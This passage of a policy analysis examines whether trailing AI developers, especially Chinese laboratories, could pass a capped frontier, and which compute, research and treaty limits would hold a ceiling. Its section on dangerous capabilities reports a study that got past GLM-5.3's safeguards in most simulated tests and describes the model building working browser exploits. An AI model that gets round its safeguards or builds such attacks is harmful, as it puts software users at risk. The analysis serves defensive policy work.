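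AI Futures Project's judgement about a US halt implies that China would lose between a third and two thirds of its pace, which falls almost entirely within the same range. Both estimates are rough, but they rest on different grounds. For large Chinese laboratories, the evidence fits a value of s, the share of efficiency gains that would end with the leaders' work, between 0.2 and 0.7. A value near zero is hard to reconcile with how much effort these companies put into obtaining American models' outputs, and a value near one is even harder to reconcile with MLA, GRPO and the reasoning models that developers have trained without a teacher.

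Some developers also depend on the leaders much more than others. ByteDance and Alibaba have their own data and engineers, so they would probably lose less from a cap than MiniMax, which accounted for most of the exchanges Anthropic reported. Volunteer groups and most academics could do little without other people's weights, but they would lose their source of progress only if the Chinese companies that now supply those weights also stopped advancing or stopped publishing.

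## Which developers could pass a frozen frontier, and how soon

If a cap left out any large American company, that company would probably be the first to pass a frozen frontier, followed by one of the leading Chinese laboratories. Both are within months of the leaders and have enough chips to train a very large model. Universities and volunteer groups have so little compute that they would probably have to wait for someone else's model and improve it.

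### How far behind they are now

Published lags differ partly because they measure different things. Raschka uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December Kimi was 93 days behind, because a model's lag measured this way grows by a day each day until its developer replaces it.

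Epoch AI smooths out this effect by averaging over 2026. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points on its index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Lags in hacking ability tend to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares scores on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index, though some of those scores come from only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests, including attacks on simulated networks. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the lag is now shorter than the six to ten months AISI estimated for most of 2025.

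The choice of test matters too. *How far behind are open models?*, written after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, compared results on nine benchmarks with public questions and eight with secret ones.

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability (Raschka) | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Amazon's Ergo, general ability (Raschka) | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |
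| Best open-weight models of 2026, general ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3, cybersecurity (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Best open-weight models in July 2026, cybersecurity (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| Open-weight models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Open-weight models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The difference between the last two rows would be expected if developers of open-weight models tune them for tests they can see. Headline scores can therefore overstate what these models can do. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when the model came out, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on the scale it uses for new releases, above GPT-6 Astra's 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5's 58. But *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, the open-weight models struggled even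 with the well-defined tasks, which the best closed models did fairly well. The lag is probably three or four months on benchmarks, but longer for much practical work.

All these figures also compare released models. A cap that froze the leaders' internal systems would put the target somewhat higher.

### Large laboratories outside the cap

If a cap covered only Anthropic and OpenAI, Google would probably pass the frozen frontier within months. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index in October, three points below the best models from those two companies. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2, which scored 174 and widened Google's gap to eight points. That equals the average gap for open-weight models, but Google can train at a scale that no open-weight developer outside the largest technology companies can match.

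Even a cap that also covered Google would leave several rich companies uncapped. SpaceX owns Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Amazon's best open-weight model is about six months behind, and a shortage of money doesn't explain its lack of progress. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in a single year. Any of them left outside a cap would have a strong commercial reason to keep developing AI, since its main competitors could no longer improve their products.

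These companies' compute is also likely to grow quickly. The AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and 72 per cent of the capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). For this reason, nearly every serious proposal would cover all large American developers, which makes Chinese laboratories the more important case.

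### Chinese laboratories

About 10 per cent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to China, a seventh of the American share. Dan Wang, a writer on China, gives the same ratio in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Parrack puts it at nine to one. The gap between individual companies is smaller. Parrack estimates a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable.

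China's own chip production is much further behind. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Chinese companies make up some of the difference by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

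Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They counted cooling units in satellite photographs to work out how much power the servers could draw, and used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips the servers contain. Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's computing power, and Horinger is likely to stay far behind it until at least 2028.

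But even 81,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less training compute than that. Huawei's chips may run less efficiently, and the campus probably serves many customers. Still, a Chinese company with access to a site like this could train a model at the scale of a frozen American one, though it would find it harder to get enough compute for all the experiments beforehand.

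How fast Chinese compute will grow is uncertain. Epoch AI thinks the gap with the United States is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production. Chinese developers also have less to spend. Alibaba, one of the richest, plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, less than a tenth of what the four American companies planned for a single year. However, because a frozen frontier is a fixed target, a Chinese laboratory could reach it by improving its own compute and methods enough, even if the gap in chips did not narrow.

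The crossing-time formula gives a rough range of six months to two years and eight months for the Chinese laboratory to pass the leader. This assumes that the leader has 3.5 to 10 times as much effective compute, that the laboratory's compute grows between 1.4-fold and 2.5-fold a year, that methods were improving sixfold a year before the cap, and that the cap ends between 20 and 70 per cent of that improvement. Six months may be too short, since an American company probably has better methods as well as more compute.

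Chinese companies have good reasons to continue. They compete with one another as well as with American firms, and Epoch AI sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan that the government is becoming more interested in artificial general intelligence. An American halt would also give Chinese companies their first realistic chance to lead.

### Open-weight companies elsewhere

About 18 per cent of new AI compute since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. That is more than China's share, but it is spread over many countries, and some of it already serves Chinese customers. No company in those countries has the combination of money, chips and staff that the largest Chinese developers have. Mistral, in Paris, has attracted researchers from OpenAI, but Epoch AI still considers it relatively short of compute.

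These companies can start from other people's weights, so anyone who can afford to adapt the best open-weight model trails the frontier by roughly as much as that model does. How long that lag stays short depends on decisions by a few companies. When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, the model was only 71 days behind the closed frontier, and Meta's chief executive was calling open source the path forward. Meta later moved towards closed models, then said it would eventually release open versions of them. Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek's success with R1, while Alibaba has shown signs of closing its best models.

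In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert thinks the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than ability. Developers need revenue to fund further investment, and it is harder to earn money from a model that anyone can download. A cap on the leading developers could improve the economics by letting an open-weight company build the best model on the market, but that company might then prefer to keep it closed.

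### Academics and volunteers

A university group with 100 H100s would be well equipped by academic standards but have about a ten-thousandth of the capacity of Colossus 2. Its chips would take nearly 80 years to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40 per cent of their top speed. Academic budgets grow slowly, so most of the growth in the group's compute would come from cheaper chips. A group this far behind would take roughly seven to 12 years to match a frozen leader, according to the earlier estimates.

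Volunteers could pool more hardware. If 10,000 people each contributed a home computer a tenth as fast as an H100, they would together have the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in about eight years. Training would take longer in practice because the computers have to exchange updates throughout, and home internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre.

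A cap would hardly affect academics' and volunteers' reasons to continue, since academics publish whether or not their models lead the field and volunteers don't need investors. Both groups could pass the frozen frontier much sooner in a narrow subject. They could also pass it much sooner in general capability if a company released weights close to the frozen level and the remaining improvement was inexpensive. An academic's lag therefore depends mostly on the best model someone else has published.

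### Published estimates of the catch-up time

AI Futures Project expects China to take about a year to catch up after an American halt, although it puts the current American lead at only four to eight months. On those figures, having less to copy would slow China's progress by two thirds if the lead is four months, by half if it is six, and by a third if it is eight.

MIRI estimates that trailing developers would catch up with a frozen frontier in about six months. A follower that starts six months behind could do that only if it kept its full speed after the leaders stopped, which seems unlikely given how much effort Chinese companies put into learning from American models. MIRI's estimate would be easier to defend if the real lead were closer to three months, as Raschka's measurement of Kimi suggests. Wang puts the lead at six to nine months, and a follower nine months behind would need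 a year and a half to catch up at half its former pace.

MIRI also considers an agreement that stops both American and Chinese developers, and expects the next most advanced actor to need a couple of years to catch up. AI Futures Project hopes to gain decades, but assumes an agreement that controls every developer's capabilities. A treaty between two countries would not cover companies and compute elsewhere, and those companies could start from any Chinese weights already public. Two years is plausible for a newcomer if someone funds it well.

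None of these estimates covers how long China would stay ahead. Parrack argues that America's most important advantage is in compute, where its lead is several years, rather than in research, where it is a few months. If China caught up, American companies could resume and do research faster with their extra chips. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. A single national project would have far more chips than any one Chinese laboratory has today, which would shorten the time China needs to overtake and make the lead harder to win back.

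### Export controls as a partial test

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions are the closest thing to an experiment on what a trailing developer can do when a government withholds something it needs.

On most measures, the restricted laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier, and Epoch AI finds that their gaps in capability and overall compute have changed little. They have repeatedly passed levels at which a cap might have frozen the leaders. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 157 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in March 2026, and GLM-5.3 had scored 160 by September. The restricted laboratories have also passed every American model of 2023 and 2024, though after a longer delay.

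That record is weaker evidence for the overtaking thesis than it seems, because the leaders kept advancing. While Z.ai was building GLM-5.3, it could query models stronger than GPT-5.4, read about newer methods, and see which capabilities were possible. Chinese developers have passed earlier frontiers while more advanced models existed to learn from. Under a cap, they would have to pass the frontier without that help.

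The restriction also had gaps. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that chips suited to running models continued to reach China until recently, and that officials took months to act on warnings. It concludes that the controls have substantially slowed Chinese AI but are not an absolute barrier, partly because they affect the whole industry more than any single training run. A country short of chips can still give one favoured project what it needs and leave the others short. So a Chinese model that nearly matches an American one doesn't show that the controls failed or that compute is unimportant.

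A better test may have started in November 2026. *AI*, a commentator's newsletter (Parekh, 2026), reports that Washington and the American laboratories both moved that month to block smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, which makes GLM-5.3, had already said that the gap might be widening.

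A wider gap alone would be weak evidence for the ceiling thesis, since it could come from the leaders speeding up. The more useful measure is how fast Chinese models improve in absolute terms, and only a near standstill would strongly favour the thesis. If the lag grew from six months to nine over a year, Chinese laboratories would still have made nine months' worth of American progress in 12 months. It would also be hard to tell how much of the lost ground came from fewer chips and how much from less copying, because the two restrictions began together.

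### How a cap would change incentives

A cap would also change how fast trailing developers advance by redirecting money, staff and customers. No government has imposed one, so the evidence is indirect.

Staff are the most likely to move. Wang says that American laboratories attract Chinese researchers with higher salaries, more compute and talented colleagues. A cap would make the extra compute much less useful, and if some researchers left, their colleagues might follow. Epoch AI finds that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, but they made that choice when the best research was in America. Researchers would still have a financial reason to stay as long as the capped companies earned well from their existing models.

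The leading developers might earn very well under a freeze. If the rule made them devote all their compute to customers, as AI Futures Project suggests, they would have far more capacity to sell and could cut prices. This would hurt trailing developers, which compete largely on cost. Kimi K3.1 Pro sells at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, so a modest price cut by the leaders could remove much of its appeal. Customers would have a reason to switch only once a trailing developer had something better, but they could then switch quickly, bringing revenue and training data, including their feedback. Lambert thinks closed laboratories may gain an advantage from reinforcement learning on their users' feedback.

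Investors might move to uncapped developers or pull back from AI altogether. The strongest argument for a general fall in investment is that much spending on AI depends on people expecting better models. If the leaders stopped buying chips for training, chipmakers would have less revenue to spend on new designs, and compute would get cheaper more slowly for everyone. But before that happened, the chips the leaders no longer wanted would go to others at a discount, which would help trailing developers in any country that could legally buy them.

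China could also decide to slow down. AI Futures Project thinks this is possible because China's leaders also want AI development to be safe, and it expects that matching restrictions could lead to a formal agreement. But the group is hoping for this, not predicting it, and the signs Epoch AI sees in the Five-Year Plan suggest China won't slow down. The Chinese government would find it harder to stop its companies if it believed they were a year from leading than if it believed they would always be behind.

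### Less warning of dangerous capabilities

When the leaders stay ahead, the lag gives everyone else time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer. It begins when a capability first appears at the frontier and ends when the capability is widely available. Toner argues that governments can't stop the spread for long without very intrusive controls, so they should use the buffer to make society more resilient.

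Events in 2026 show how such a buffer works. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated software exploits entirely by itself. It gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within five months, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and anyone could download it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, using simple techniques that did not work on protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experiments also found serious abilities. GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

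If a cap had stopped the leading developers in March at the level of GPT-5.4, GLM-5.3 would have been the strongest hacking model in the world when it came out, judging by Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Defenders would have had no head start, and the first model with these abilities would have been one nobody could withdraw. GLM-5.3 might have arrived later or been weaker, since American agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling GPT-5.5, which would not have existed under the cap. But a delay of a few months would not have made up for losing the preparation that took place between April and September.

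Outsiders might also have less warning of new capabilities. AISI uses the gap between closed and open-weight models to anticipate when a capability will be available without safeguards. In December, it found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June. If Kimi had been ahead of every closed model, AISI would have had no earlier closed model to learn from. A Chinese laboratory could also keep its strongest system private, and foreign governments might then not learn of the capability until somebody used it.

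Defenders would still have some advantages. Parrack points out that if American and Chinese models were about equal, the United States could run roughly nine times as many copies as China, enough to put several AI defenders against each attacker. That would help most with work that improves with effort, such as checking large amounts of code for familiar kinds of flaw. It would help much less if the attacker's model could find flaws that the frozen models could not recognise. The capped companies could restart training to catch up, but a new model takes months to train and test, and the attacker's weights might already be public.

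## What limits beyond the leading labs would be needed to hold a ceiling

Trailing developers can pass a capped leader by buying more compute, finding better methods and copying what others have already worked out. A frontier cap limits only the copying, because it stops the leading labs from producing new things to copy. Governments would need to limit all three to hold a ceiling.

Tracking chips and limiting how many a developer can gather would slow the growth of compute. It would also slow research somewhat, because experiments need chips, but researchers would keep improving methods with the chips they had. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that a cap on training compute would not pause AI even if governments set it below what developers commonly use. Keeping capability fixed therefore means restricting research too. Governments could limit copying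 by making laboratories guard their unpublished methods and by restricting both training on AI-written data and further training of open-weight models.

### A draft agreement covering every developer

The most complete attempt to combine these measures is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and press other states to join. Members would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until developers could do it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

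| Activity | Size | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval by US and Chinese inspectors, using only listed methods |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Any training | Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only at declared sites that inspectors monitor |

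The proposed limit on new models, 10²⁴ FLOP, is low. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and because better methods would soon get more out of the same compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists looser proposals, with outright bans starting at 10²⁵ FLOP in one and 10²⁷ in two others, including Aguirre's. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in about six years. At sixfold a year, it would take about four years.

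The limit on further training is meant for open-weight models. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using weights they have already downloaded, but think governments can prevent large modifications.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Running efficiently, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A group with a small hidden cluster would therefore struggle to train a forbidden new model. But it could reach the limit for modifying an existing model in ten weeks, so the draft is weaker against developers who start from released weights.

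Under the draft agreement, owners of larger clusters would have 120 days to bring them under monitoring. Big data centres could stay in place under private ownership, while smaller clusters might have to move. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and the coalition could limit how many chips the world produces each year. Members could not sell AI chips to states outside the agreement. If any state, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, the draft would allow sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on its data centres.

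In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it. To decide when a threshold needs to fall, the body would test models trained within the limits to measure how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that an expert panel could lower the limit whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute.

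### How far the limits would have to fall

Suppose the agreement took effect with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and methods kept improving at their former pace. To keep the most capable permitted model from improving, the coalition would have to divide the limit by three each year on the older estimate of algorithmic progress, or by six on the newer one. The table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach the falling limit at the speed the draft assumes.

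| Years after the start | Limit at threefold progress (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s | Limit at sixfold progress (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks | 2.8 × 10²² | 20 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 2 hours |

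After five years, the limit would be 243 times lower if progress is threefold a year and nearly 7,800 times lower if it is sixfold. In both cases it would be below 10²² FLOP, the level under which the draft originally requires no oversight.

For an unmonitored cluster to still need two years to break the limit, the permitted cluster size would have to shrink at the same rate. It would fall to a single H100 after two and a half years at threefold annual progress, or a year and a half at sixfold. After a little over four and a half years at the slower rate, or just under three at the faster, it would fall to the level of a home computer a tenth as fast as an H100, and the coalition would have to monitor home computers from then on.

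These dates could be too early. Many past gains appeared only in large training runs, and gains in small runs were estimated at about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the limit would take more than 12 years to reach the home computer. Better chips would bring the date forward, which is one reason the draft restricts research on chips as well as algorithms.

### Why the draft restricts research

The falling threshold is also Scher and colleagues' main reason for limiting research. If methods keep improving, they write, consumer computers will eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor these computers, and think that doing so would be wrong even if it were possible.

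Sudden drops in the compute needed would not give the coalition time to adjust, as a steady decline would. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. They also worry that approaches other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start. They think much more efficient algorithms probably exist, because people learn from much less data than current models do.

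The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts work on training across scattered small clusters, because success would let developers avoid the monitored sites. If the coalition banned a line of research outright, nobody could fund, teach or publish it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

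Checking compliance is harder for research than for chips, since ideas leave no physical trace. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms that might help, though some need years of development. For secret projects, he relies most on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. For known AI companies, he favours automated review. An AI system would read a company's code and report only possible violations, so inspectors would not need to see trade secrets. Closer supervision has a precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

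One of his mechanisms relies on violators needing large clusters. A secret group might invent a better training method on a small hidden cluster, but it would want a large one to build a powerful model, and the coalition would be monitoring most of those. Inspectors reviewing the training code there could look for undeclared methods. This wouldn't catch a group that also had a large secret data centre.

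A law can slow a field down without catching everyone, because most researchers want legal jobs and investors avoid criminal projects. Scher expects total effort on frontier AI research to fall to 1–10 per cent of its former level, a figure he calls speculative and sensitive to how credible enforcement is. If progress fell in proportion, a sixfold yearly gain would become about 20 per cent a year at a tenth of the effort and 2 per cent at a hundredth. The limit on clusters would then take at least 28 years, instead of three, to shrink to the size of a home computer.

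If nine-tenths of researchers stopped working on AI, progress would probably fall by less than nine-tenths, because many researchers now duplicate one another's work and AI systems could replace some of those who left. Even so, restrictions that only partly worked could make a limit last a decade or more instead of a few years.

### Hidden clusters and AI researchers

Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of a set of recent innovations with no more than eight H100s, which is a serious problem for the draft. Scher describes clusters of that size as effectively undetectable, and the draft lets people own twice as many chips without monitoring. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. Under their timetable, registration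 of clusters of 16 chips would run into the second year.

A ceiling is easier to hold if the most valuable improvements prove useful only in large experiments, because the people testing them need more chips and are easier to find. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a scenario by AI Futures Project, one commenter objects to writing as if restricting giant data centres were enough to prevent extinction. Another replies that a small laboratory is unlikely to discover a new route to superintelligence, since about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. That percentage describes past progress, and a new approach might not depend on scale in the same way.

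AI that does research is a bigger problem, and the problem has grown since Scher and colleagues wrote. In August 2025 they judged that existing models could do little to advance AI by themselves, so their draft lets monitored chips keep running them. Today's models can carry out days of research work. A coalition that froze AI at today's level would therefore also have to control what people used the models for. Barnett's *The Closing Window* describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could check everything the chips were doing for forbidden work, such as AI research, or verify that the chips ran only approved models.

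Either method covers only chips the inspectors know about, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Scher notes that a secret project now needs both skilled people and compute, but will need only compute once AI can do the research. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem. If the best open-weight models can already replace a good part of a research team, a ban on research would be much weaker than it would have been in 2025.

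### Lost freedom, lost benefits and absent states

Restricting research would have major drawbacks even if it worked. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They answer that an uncontrolled race could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people, which would be worse for freedom. That answer is convincing only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Others would see researchers being tracked and papers censored to guard against a remote danger.

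Deciding which research to forbid would also be difficult. A method that helps a hospital train a diagnostic model on fewer scans might also help a general model learn from less text. Scher points out that the consequences of research are hard to predict, which would make it hard to approve or reject plans before the work begins. He warns that bad actors could use some of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate science, and that careless officials could do harm without meaning to.

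States might refuse to join, or join and later leave. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and let the coalition remove or disable its large clusters. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions, and Scher and colleagues concede that their barriers might fail in the same way. They also say the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

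Staying in a pause could also become less attractive over time. Gan models a joint pause between two rival countries that monitor each other. Cooperation lasts as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs neither country more than it gains from the pause. But the more chips they add during the pause, the less time either has to respond if the other cheats. In Gan's example, cooperation can last until about month 19. It lasts until month 25 if both countries do matching safety research that the other can verify, and until nearly month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These months depend on invented inputs, but the results suggest that limiting chip production, which the draft allows, could matter as much as limiting training.

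### Capping the leaders for a limited time

Governments that don't expect a cap on the leaders to last could still impose one, use the time for safety work or diplomacy, and lift it before a rival got ahead. Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project recommends a version of this more modest plan in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He would pause American AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

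The length of the delay from a pause depends on what the pause stops. According to Lifland's modelling, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while research continued would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. A rule that made companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model to improve its successors, as Amodei has suggested, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A ban on training runs alone could therefore leave most of the acceleration in place.

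The effect on the leader's advantage is harder to work out. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman describes two simplified models of what happens when a paused lab resumes work. In one, chips and knowledge keep accumulating during the pause, and the lab quickly catches up to where it would have been. In the other, the lab resumes at its old pace, so a year's pause leaves it permanently a year behind where it would have been.

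Suppose a laboratory with an eight-month lead pauses for six months while its rival continues at full speed. If the laboratory then makes up all the progress it missed, it soon has its eight-month lead again. If it only resumes its old pace, its lead shrinks to two months. Stein-Perlman expects a lead somewhere between the two.

He gives several reasons to doubt a complete recovery. Developers learn from each training run, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the same team had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, attract researchers and help with further research, and a paused laboratory misses these benefits. A company that kept doing research during the pause would recover more than one that stopped entirely.

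The rapid catch-up that protects the leader's advantage after a pause also cancels part of the pause's safety benefit. A laboratory that catches up quickly passes through two years' worth of new capabilities in perhaps a few months, just when researchers most need time to study them. Stein-Perlman advises deciding in advance what will follow a ceiling, and preferably raising it gradually. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof also prefers caps that rise at an adjustable rate, because nobody can know beforehand when a pause would be most useful.

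### Deciding when to lift a cap

Past treaties offer little guidance on how to decide that a restriction has done its job and can end. Finke examined agreements on warships, nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their provisions mostly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that way in 2002, and Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty by giving notice.

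Finke compares possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it may arrive before AI is safe, and companies could prepare to race on the day it expired. Governments could wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but a good record with capped models is weak evidence about stronger ones, and someone who wanted to prolong the cap could stage an accident. An expert council could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its verdict.

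He recommends a five-year agreement that sets up a new organisation to propose the conditions. If the members couldn't agree on them in that time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society.

Finke thinks every state able to develop frontier AI would probably sign, but in case some do not, he would let members withdraw at four months' notice. He imagines a state outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so members who gave notice at once would be free of the limit at about the time the newcomer finished building. Under the 12-month notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the newcomer could be ready eight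 months before they were. That draft makes leaving slow and difficult because it is designed to prevent a race, by force if necessary.

A cap on American companies alone would need a larger safety margin. If a Chinese laboratory needed a year to catch up, and the Americans needed four months to train and test a new model, the Americans would have to resume after eight months. They would have to resume earlier if they couldn't see how far the Chinese laboratory had got.

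### Years or decades

Scher and colleagues aim to keep AI capability nearly fixed everywhere, for decades if necessary. To do that, they need control of chips, control of research and almost universal participation, and a failure in any one could eventually undo the others. A temporary cap on the leaders needs much less, but its expected effect lasts months, or at best a few years. It isn't meant to limit what trailing developers can eventually reach.

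AI Futures Project's preferred plan, Plan A, lies between the two. Scott Alexander, who helped write parts of it, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States and China would jointly control the supply of chips and raise a shared capability ceiling through the early 2030s. They would then pause once AI was about as capable as the best human minds and use it to work on safety, with superintelligence arriving around 2040. The planners expect inspectors to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and calculate that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5 per cent.

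Alexander doesn't think the deal could last indefinitely, because arms control agreements tend to collapse and better chips and algorithms would eventually let someone train dangerous AI on academic hardware. Easy measures could slow that progress, but he thinks stopping it completely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general slowdown of the economy. Plan A is therefore meant to be complete before the limits fail.

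The choice depends mainly on how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so he values a domestic pause mainly as a step towards an agreement with China. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that could continue if five years weren't enough. Starting later would make such an agreement harder to enforce. If methods improve sixfold a year, a one-year delay means the compute limit must be one-sixth as high to hold AI at the same level.
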